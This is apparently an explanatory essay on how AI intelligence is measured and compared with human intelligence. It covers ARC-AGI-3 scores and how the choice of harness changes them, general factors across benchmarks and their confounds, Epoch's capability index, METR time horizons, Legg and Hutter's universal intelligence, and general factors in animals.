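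The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small video games with no instructions. The player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player has to work out by trial and error what the objects are, what the actions do and how to win. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, relying only on basic notions that their designers call core knowledge (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*).

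The score is based on how many actions a player needs. To set the standard, the organisers tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. A player scores 100 per cent by completing every level of every game in no more actions than the median. About half the people who finish a level need more actions than that, and the median excludes people who fail. So although 100 per cent is the human baseline, a person who scored it would be an exceptional player.

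These are some of the best scores in 2026 under ARC Prize's standard conditions. The first is from Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, and the others are from ARC Prize.

| Month | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

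ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, reports that both new models scored below 0.5 per cent on the test.

Some smaller models do well on one version of the test and very badly on the next, although the same organisation made both to measure reasoning about new problems. In the running table, Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 61.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, about the same as the average test-taker, but 2.82 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7 and 2.55 per cent. The scoring exaggerates the contrast because it penalises wasted actions, and testing conditions may have contributed. But ordinary people picked up the ARC-AGI-3 games without training, and someone who was better than average at the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles would probably not be hopeless at them.

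The largest models now do well on both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency under conditions that suited it. The model used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, the organisers had expected even a successful model to need far more trial and error than a person.

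Whether Astra learns as efficiently as people depends on what counts as learning. The score counts only actions within a game, not earlier practice. A developer could build thousands of similar games and train a model on them, and the model would then need fewer actions in the test games. People also bring experience, such as years of handling objects and perhaps of playing video games. There is no common unit for measuring these two kinds of preparation, so the score fairly compares how many actions people and Astra take, but not how much they practiced beforehand.

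ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complicated and open-ended.

### Deciding what counts as the test-taker

On the same day in September, ARC Prize gave Astra two scores on the same set of games, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes each screen to the model and sends the model's actions back to the game.

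The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, lets a model use the memory features its developer built. With this harness, Astra kept its hidden reasoning from one step to the next, and software condensed long histories instead of cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
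|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it, and the adapter runs were also cheaper. The table suggests that, on the standard harness, much of the computing repeated work the model had already done.

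OpenAI had raised this issue in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for everyone to keep the comparison fair. The Decoder also reports a dispute over whether that setup relied on an outdated OpenAI interface.

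Comparing scores from different harnesses can easily mislead. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, as The Next Web itself had done. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7, still a very large improvement. The latest figures require the same care. In November 2026, ARC Prize's table listed GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent and two Google and Anthropic models at 99.09 and 97.72. The table doesn't list the harness, but its figure for GPT-6 is 99.95, so these scores probably come from the adapter.

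Zeng and colleagues, an outside team, went further with a harness called Schema. The model writes each game's rules as a computer program, checks the program against what happens on the screen, and uses it to plan. They report 95.35 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, compared with 13.33 per cent with the official harness. ARC Prize has not verified this result, and the method favoured a high score, since the team reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better result. Even so, reruns alone would not easily explain a rise from 13 to 95 per cent with the same model.

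Anyone testing a machine has to decide whether its memory is part of the test-taker or a tool. The question hardly comes up with people, because an examiner can't remove a person's memory and the rules forbid calculators and notes from home. There is a good case for counting a machine's memory as part of the test-taker, since people remember their own reasoning from one move to the next and would surely do worse if they forgot it after each one. A program that writes and runs other programs looks more like a tool, and ARC Prize notes that the people it tested had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad. But the boundary is a matter of convention, and in this case where it is drawn changes the score by 37 percentage points.

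### Calibrating difficulty to the whole human population

"Human level" also depends on which people the models are compared with. Romero and colleagues cite a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts in the subject average about 70 per cent, and they report scores of 85 to 88 per cent for leading models. The same models might look better or worse on easier questions or against a different group of people.

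They propose to use everyone in the world as the standard. A language model first rates each question on 18 dimensions, such as knowledge, attention and quantitative reasoning, with levels from 0 to 5 or more according to written criteria. The researchers then link these levels to the share of the world's population, p, that would answer correctly:

level = −log_B(p)

The base B is the factor by which the share of people who can answer a question falls from one level to the next. If B is 10, one person in ten can answer a question at level 1, one in a hundred at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 3. A model that reliably handles level 3 questions in some dimension could do something that only one person in a thousand can, whichever benchmark the questions came from.

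Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers used language models to estimate p, the share of people worldwide who would answer a question correctly. They started with questions from existing tests, including school surveys and the UK Biobank. For each question, they gave the model the wording, a description of a group that had taken the test, and the share of that group that had answered correctly. The model then estimated p, taking into account factors such as age, schooling and how much people forget after leaving school.

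To check the method, Romero and colleagues had the models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. This worked well on ICAR, a set of reasoning questions, where the estimates were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted results. On TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science in schools, the estimates were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true figures at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' unadjusted results correlated better, at about 0.83.

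Extrapolating from a sample to all of humanity is much harder than extrapolating from part of a sample to the whole of it. This makes the TIMSS result the more worrying one, since it involves many countries with different schools. Romero and colleagues also found that errors grew with cultural distance, and warn that the language models' Western bias could end up in the scale.

The levels meant very different things in different dimensions. For the volume of material in a question, the base B was about 32, so each extra level divided the share of people who succeed by about 32. For knowledge it was about 5. For comprehension and spatial reasoning it was about 1, so questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people. The formula breaks down when the base is exactly 1. Guessing may partly explain the low bases, since many questions were multiple choice. If everyone guesses on a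 question with four options, a quarter of them are right, and with a base of 10 the question gets a level of only 0.6, however hard it is.

To correct for this, Romero and colleagues use different bases for different dimensions, and they find that current AI stands higher in knowledge than in the other dimensions. They also describe their levels as a ratio scale in Stevens's sense. The scale does have a natural zero, the point where everyone succeeds, but a level, like an IQ, measures how rare a performance is among people rather than an amount of ability.

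The proposal is therefore a better version of the human norms behind an IQ, with a clearly defined population and a separate figure for each ability. If someone collected the data, it could replace vague claims about "human level" with statements such as "this model answers questions that one adult in fifty can answer". But it can't measure ability far beyond that of people. With a base of 10, a question that only one living person could answer would be at level 9.9, and a question that nobody can answer has no level.

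## Whether AI benchmark scores share a general factor

Researchers can also compare AI systems only with each other, to see whether those that do well on one test tend to do well on others. If they do, AI systems have a general factor of their own, which may or may not resemble the human one.

Researchers look for a general factor with Spearman's method, using models in place of schoolchildren and benchmarks in place of school subjects. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers give to many models. Well-known ones include MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (writing short programs) and GPQA (graduate-level science). Researchers put the scores in a grid with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then correlate the columns and calculate how much of the variance the first dimension accounts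 for.

### How large the first factor is

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) summarises two early studies that gave different answers. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and the general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance, according to Krakauer.

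Later studies mostly agree that one dimension dominates. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, and Zhu both took their scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the scores of open models, which anyone can download and modify, on 19 kinds of reasoning task. Krakauer collected scores mainly from developers' own reports.

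| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% (of shared variance) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Kearns's figure leaves out the variance specific to each test, so it is not comparable with the others. The others are all above the 40 to 60 per cent of variance that the first component typically explains in human test batteries.

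Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analyzed answers to individual questions instead of total scores. They compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 open models and six benchmarks, and preferred the one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This structure predicted held-out answers only slightly better than one with six unrelated factors, but it reproduced the correlations between questions much better. Every structure they tried underestimated how closely questions from different benchmarks were related.

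Zhu also tested how much a single number leaves out. Four of the 12 benchmarks imitate paid work or tasks that take many steps. Zhu predicted the scores on each of these from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the 11 accounted for 77 per cent of the variance, a correlation of about 0.88. Using three factors raised this to 81 per cent, though the average did better with some other statistical methods. So if we know how a model does on most benchmarks, we can predict its score on another much better than we can usually predict a person's score on one test from their score on another.

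### Why the factor means less than it does in people

In a primary school, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. A psychologist who tested the children and ignored their ages would find a strong general factor, and shoe size would load highly on it. Spearman avoided this problem at his preparatory school by adjusting the examination results for age.

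Release dates cause the same problem with AI models. Newer models do better on nearly every benchmark because developers build them to improve on older ones. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounts for 47 per cent of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72 per cent of the variance in GPQA scores. In Zhu's data, it accounts for about half of the variance in the first factor.

Larger models also tend to do better at everything. The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Size accounts for 47 per cent of the variance in Kearns's first factor.

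Krakauer points out that models also learn from much the same text, since developers all draw on the internet. A model trained on more of this text will probably know more history and more chemistry, even if knowing history doesn't help it with chemistry. Developers also know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, and can work on all of them at once. A school that drilled its pupils on every part of an IQ test would produce a similar pattern.

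Finally, models are not separate test-takers in the way that people are. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries in their data are modified versions of a small number of base models. Zhu's 96 entries come from 89 models, because some appear more than once with different settings for how much they reason before answering. Counting these related entries separately makes the results look more certain than they are and gives the largest families of models too much influence.

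### Separating shared ability from shared progress

The best remedy would be to compare many separately trained models with the same release date and the same amount of training compute. None of these studies had such a sample, so researchers predicted each model's score from its release date or size and analysed how far its actual score was above or below the prediction.

| Adjustment | What the study measured | Before | After |
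|---|---|---|---|
| Release date (Krakauer) | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |
| Release date (Zhu) | First factor's share of shared variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Size (Kearns) | Average correlation between tests | 0.64 | 0.48 |

A substantial general factor remains in all three cases. If all of Kearns's tests correlated equally, the first component's share would fall from about 66 to 51 per cent, which is within the human range. Zhu's result is much less certain, with a 95 per cent interval from a rise of 5 percentage points to a fall of 33.

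Zhu also tried to adjust for training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, but had figures for only 58 models. In this smaller group, adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3 points. Zhu attributes this to overlap between date and compute, since later models tend to be larger. Overlap would explain why adjusting for compute adds little to the drop, but not why it makes the drop smaller. With so few models, the smaller drop may be due to chance.

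Kearns concludes that the general factor is a proxy for size and should not be treated as an ability. His main evidence is a statistical model that includes size, in which three smaller factors replace the dominant one. They account for 41, 36 and 14 per cent of the shared variance. But the model also converts the test scores to a scale based on the odds of a correct answer. When Kearns made that conversion without including size, he got almost the same three factors, with 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The change of scale therefore seems to have split the factor, with little contribution from the adjustment for size. All three factors also rise with size, so a general factor may lie above them, as it did with Thurstone's primary abilities.

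The general factor could be real even if size explains it. Some psychologists explain g itself by the speed or efficiency of nerve cells, and size could play the same role in AI models. Hardy and colleagues interpret their results in roughly this way. They found that the general factor rose consistently with size, while most factors specific to one benchmark hardly did. Release date is different because a date cannot make a model better. It stands in for the improvements in data, design and training that developers made over time, which may have little in common.

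### Whether the general factor is getting weaker

Krakauer came closest to comparing models of the same date, by comparing models from the same period. He collected scores for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 42 per cent of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had a score, because developers seldom run old benchmarks on new models and some benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out. Eight benchmarks had enough models in common to correlate their scores, and all 28 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.82.

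He then divided the models into four periods and analysed each period separately, using MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. He argues that in 2023 all the leading developers took the same approach, building larger models and training them on more text, so the models differed mainly in how far each developer had taken it. Developers then began to specialise. Some trained models to write programs or use tools, and from September 2024 some released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In the last period, a second component accounted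 for about 35 per cent of the variance. Krakauer thinks it separates models good at working through hard problems from models good at recalling what they learned in training.

The last period has only four models, which is far too few to support this. With four models, the first component accounts for at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are, and with three it accounts for at least half. Krakauer also shuffled the scores to see what chance would produce, and even with seven models the first component accounted for 64 per cent or more of the variance about one time in twenty. He accepts that the figures for the last period are only descriptive and that his data do not confirm a second factor.

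The comparison between the two middle periods is somewhat stronger. When Krakauer added GPQA as a fifth benchmark, the share fell from 92 to 77 per cent, with seven models in each period. He regards this drop as real and attributes it to the growing differences between models. However, there are two other possible explanations:

- The earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six. Models improved a lot during those 13 months, which would have raised the correlations between benchmarks.
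- By 2024, the best models were getting close to full marks on some of the benchmarks. When most scores are near the top, the remaining differences are small and partly random, which weakens the correlations, much as the narrow range of scores did among Thurstone's students.

When Krakauer instead pooled the models, adding them one at a time in order of release, the first component always explained at least 90 per cent of the variance in scores on the four benchmarks.

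He also looked for trade-offs between abilities by removing the first component and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concluded that the general factor hides specialisation. But negative correlations are almost guaranteed here because the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component. Removing it is much like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders then add up to about zero, so a model that is above zero on one benchmark must be below zero on others. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

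The exceptions are more informative. MATH and GPQA still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests that hard problems and more routine ones form separate clusters. Hardy and colleagues have better evidence of a trade-off. In their data, models set up to follow instructions in a chat scored much higher on the factor specific to following instructions and lower on the one for informal reasoning, though the drop was less consistent.

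### Ability or achievement

Ilić and Gignac called their factor "artificial general ability", but left open whether it reflects intelligence or mainly achievement. Most benchmarks resemble school or university examinations. A student who has had ten years of good teaching will do better in history, chemistry and mathematics than one who has had five, so differences in schooling alone would produce much the same correlations between subjects as differences in intelligence.

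This is hard to settle even in people, because their general factors for intelligence and school achievement are closely related. A sensible approach is to give models tasks that are new to them and see whether the models with high scores on ordinary benchmarks also do best.

Haznitrama and colleagues tried something close to this by giving ten models three tests that psychologists use with patients: matrix puzzles, a search through boxes for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting task whose rule changes without warning. The models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on ordinary benchmarks, as we would expect if the general factor extended beyond exam questions.

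The matrices did not fit this pattern when the models received them as pictures. Scores on them had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on ordinary benchmarks, although matrix puzzles are among the better measures of g in people. This result is weak because, with ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere between about −0.57 and 0.68. The models were also generally much worse with pictures than with words, so their scores may have depended more on how well they could see the figures than on how well they could reason.

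### A single scale for models

If one dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, it makes sense to try to measure it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

No single benchmark can cover the whole history of language models. One that challenges the best current model would give all the early models a score of zero, and one that was useful in 2020 would now give nearly every model full marks. Ho and colleagues therefore link benchmarks through the models that took more than one of them, much as Thorndike linked his sets of tasks through overlapping groups of people. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of all the possible combinations. Their formula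 is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50 per cent. If its capability is half a unit higher, it is expected to score 62 per cent on a benchmark with an α of 1 and 88 per cent on one with an α of 4.

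This is the Rasch formula with a different slope for each benchmark. The slopes make the formula fit better, but a given lead no longer multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every benchmark. In the example, the half-unit lead multiplies the odds by 1.6 on one benchmark and by 7.4 on the other.

The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so the ratio of two capability scores has no meaning, just like the ratio of two IQs. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a fairly easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, a ratio of 1.7. The published index uses a different zero and unit. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and GPT-5 a score of 150 on that index, a ratio of 1.2.

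Researchers also use the index to compare the speed of progress at different times, which requires equal units. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. But a scale that stretched the lower scores and squeezed the higher ones could rank all the models in the same order and show no acceleration. Their method for detecting accelerations also gave false alarms 38 per cent of the time, on average, in simulated data with no acceleration.

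Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model. Their formula predicts most benchmark scores well, but its errors follow a pattern. Several of Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tend to do the opposite. Ho and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Greg Burnham, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, in which two components account for most of the variance in similar data. The first is close to the index. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combines strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

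Strong programming and weak mathematics would be an odd combination in a person. The combination appears as a dimension among AI models because one company's models have that profile, and it could disappear if the company changed its priorities. The first component also depends to some extent on developers continuing to improve many abilities together.

### Measuring models in human working time

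METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a unit from outside the tests, the time skilled people take to complete a task. It times people on various tasks, then estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the model itself takes.

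Unlike the Epoch index, working time has a true zero, so a two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon.

The two scales agree closely on how to rank models. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, using the formula

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The table shows what this formula gives for three OpenAI models.

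| Model | Capability | Time horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes |

On the capability scale, GPT-4.5 is almost halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In working time, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about eight times the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. The same progress therefore looks steady on the capability scale and explosive in working time, and we cannot determine from the test results which description is right. For GPT-4 and GPT-5, the formula's values are fairly close to METR's own measurements of 3.5 and 214 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A later METR post, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), describes a correction that lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

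Working time has a true zero, but as with word counts, this does not give ability one. GPT-5's measured horizon is about 61 times as long as GPT-4's, but that does not make GPT-5 61 times as intelligent. An eight-hour task may consist of a hundred short ones in a row, or it may need a plan that no short task requires. The horizon also depends on which tasks the testers choose. A pocket calculator can do sums that would take a clerk all day, so it would have a very long horizon on a test of arithmetic alone.

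METR's scale also has an upper limit in practice. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that limit, so its horizon is known only to be at least 16 hours. Like the Norwegian matrices test, METR's set has too few hard tasks to show how far ahead the best performers are. Adding harder tasks is expensive, because someone has to pay skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one before it can be placed on the scale.

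## Whether intelligence forms one line that continues above humans

People choose the tasks in both benchmarks and intelligence tests. A single scale for people, animals and machines would be more convincing if it did not depend on those choices, and computer scientists have tried to build such a scale. The fourth claim, that the scale continues above the best humans, also requires that people are not close to the limit of what any mind could do.

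### One score for every possible agent

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a dog or a program. After each action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can.

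In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Legg and Hutter think almost any game, puzzle or test fits this pattern.

Their formula combines an agent's results in all environments:

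Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1. K is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Simple environments get more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that IQ tests rely on this principle too. A test-taker who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

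Suppose there were only three environments. (The program lengths are invented, and real ones would be much longer.)

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the one button that pays | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Alternate between two buttons | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

The simple learner scores 0.8 ÷ 8 + 0.5 ÷ 32, or about 0.116. The chess program scores about 0.001, although it plays perfect chess.

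Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov, below a program that only records which action has brought the best rewards after each observation. A program that also considers its last two actions ranks higher, because it can learn to alternate. One that plans two steps ahead ranks higher still. They illustrate the advantage of planning ahead with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn, while climbing gives none until the agent slides back down. But climbing and then sliding gives about five times the reward of resting for two turns.

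AIXI is at the top of the scale. It is a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody could build it, because no program can calculate K in general.

Unlike an IQ, this score does not depend on who else takes the test. It also has a true zero, meaning no reward in any environment. But nobody knows where people would fall on the scale. Legg and Hutter suspect that a person might not score much higher than some learning programs, because the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

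In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked on a version that can be calculated, but they acknowledge that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. Others object to the weights given to environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

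### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In place of a language, theorists use a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter have to choose one as their reference machine before they can calculate any complexity.

They argued that the choice of machine hardly matters. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes an environment's complexity by no more than the length of that program. They expected the program to be short for reasonable machines. But each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

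In the example above, suppose another machine has chess built in, so that chess takes 2 bits and the two button games take 8 and 9. The chess program now scores 0.25 and the simple learner about 0.004. Although neither agent has changed, the chess program scores about 60 times higher than the learner on this machine, while the learner scored more than 100 times higher on the first.

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how far this can go in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They describe an environment in which the right first action leads to "heaven", with the highest reward forever, and any other leads to "hell", with no reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9 per cent of the weight. Every agent that happens to start with the right action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001.

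Whoever designs the reference machine decides which action is right, and so can put AIXI, the supposedly perfect agent, at the bottom of the scale. Leike and Hutter also prove that for any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine that gives it a score as close to the top as one likes. They conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

A 60-year-old who knows more words and solves more puzzles than a particular 20-year-old scores higher however the two tests are weighted. Agents can't be ranked this way across all computable environments. An agent that did at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, would score higher on any reference machine, but Leike and Hutter prove that no such pair of agents exists. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards its particular choices and punishes different ones.

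These environments and machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call the machines unnatural. A defender of universal intelligence could reply that, with any sensible machine, a good learner would score higher than an agent that does nothing. That is probably true, but there is no accepted way to decide which machines are sensible. One proposal was to favor machines that others can imitate with short programs, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another option is to require a short translation to some standard machine, but there is no accepted way to choose the standard either.

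The theory therefore provides one scale for each reference machine, so there are infinitely many scales. These scales may well all rank a chatbot and a thermostat in the same order, but they may rank a chatbot and a person differently when each is much better than the other at some things. The third claim is about this second kind of comparison.

### The case against a single line

Philosophers have reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who wrote that AI might far exceed people in some ways while falling far below them in others. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

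1. General intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments.
2. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and every system does well in some and badly in others. People can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.
3. There is no non-arbitrary way to sort these goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts.
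4. When abilities correlate only weakly, reducing them to one number loses a great deal of information.
5. AI systems have a different structure and history from people, so their strengths and weaknesses are unlikely to go together as they do in people.
6. No single number can therefore say, except by an arbitrary choice, how intelligent an AI system is compared with a person.

Their first premise is almost the same as Legg and Hutter's definition, and Leike and Hutter's result supports the third. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that for any model that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will give a very different figure.

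The fourth premise is weaker than presented. People's scores on different mental tests nearly always correlate positively, often at 0.4 or more, and AI benchmarks correlate with one another even more strongly. The psychologist Howard Gardner is cited for the contrary view that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in people. Because of these correlations, a single number keeps a lot of the information in the scores within either group. The premise is much more plausible for comparisons between people and machines, because a correlation within each group doesn't determine how the two groups compare.

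Chilson and Schwitzgebel's conclusion applies to sceptics about AI as well as enthusiasts. They compare errors that no person would make, such as an image program mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, to optical illusions, which fool almost everyone without proving that people are stupid. Such an error therefore does not prove that the program has no real intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score does not prove that a chatbot has the wider abilities of a person with that score.

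One could reply that a weighted average can be useful even if the weights are arbitrary. A cost-of-living index depends on which goods it includes and how much each one counts, but it still helps people negotiate wages. In Zhu's data, the average of 11 AI benchmarks accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in scores on a twelfth. Someone who wants to know whether AI will soon do most office work can also sensibly weight tasks by what employers pay for them.

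Chilson and Schwitzgebel can accept most of this, since they object only to treating one average as the correct one. The reply shows that a forecaster doesn't need a correct average, as long as they state which abilities theirs includes. But the average can predict well only while those abilities keep rising and falling together. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) cites Krakauer's figures as evidence that AI systems are becoming more specialised instead of more general, which would make averages less useful. The last period in those figures covers only four models, so this trend is far from established.

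An AI model's overall score depends on how its ability scores are averaged as well as how they are weighted. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under a range of averaging formulas, on the grounds that a severe weakness in one ability usually impairs a person's functioning as a whole. For example, a model that scores 90, 90, 90 and 10 on four abilities has a higher arithmetic mean than a model that scores 60 on all four, but a lower geometric mean.

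| Formula | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (add, then divide by four) | 70 | 60 |
| Geometric average (multiply, then take the fourth root) | 52 | 60 |
| Harmonic average (four divided by the sum of 1/score) | 30 | 60 |

All four abilities have equal weight in every row, but the uneven model leads only in the first row. The best formula depends on how much a missing ability harms the work. Being unable to do arithmetic has little effect on a translator's work, but a surgeon has to see to operate.

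Chilson and Schwitzgebel also note that anyone who expects intelligence to grow exponentially must assume that it can be put in a linear order. This understates the requirement, because an order alone cannot distinguish exponential growth from steady growth. A forecast of exponential growth also needs a unit, so forecasters should use a quantity that has one, such as working time or computing power.

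### General factors in animals

A general factor in every species might seem to justify placing them all on one line. Researchers have found such a factor in many animals by giving individuals of the same species several learning tasks and correlating their results. *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier findings and adds an analysis of bees.

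| Animals | Share of variance from the general factor |
|---|---|
| Mice | 32.2% |
| Rats | 54.5% |
| Twelve kinds of mammal, bird and fish | 30% |
| Honeybees (tasks with colours) | 46.8% |
| Honeybees (tasks with smells) | 52.3% |
| Humans | 45.9% |

The bees first had to learn which of two colours or smells came with sugar solution and which with a bitter liquid. In the second task, the experimenters swapped the sugar and the bitter liquid. In the third, each of two signals meant sugar when it appeared alone but not when both appeared together, so a bee that added up what it had learned about each signal would get the wrong answer.

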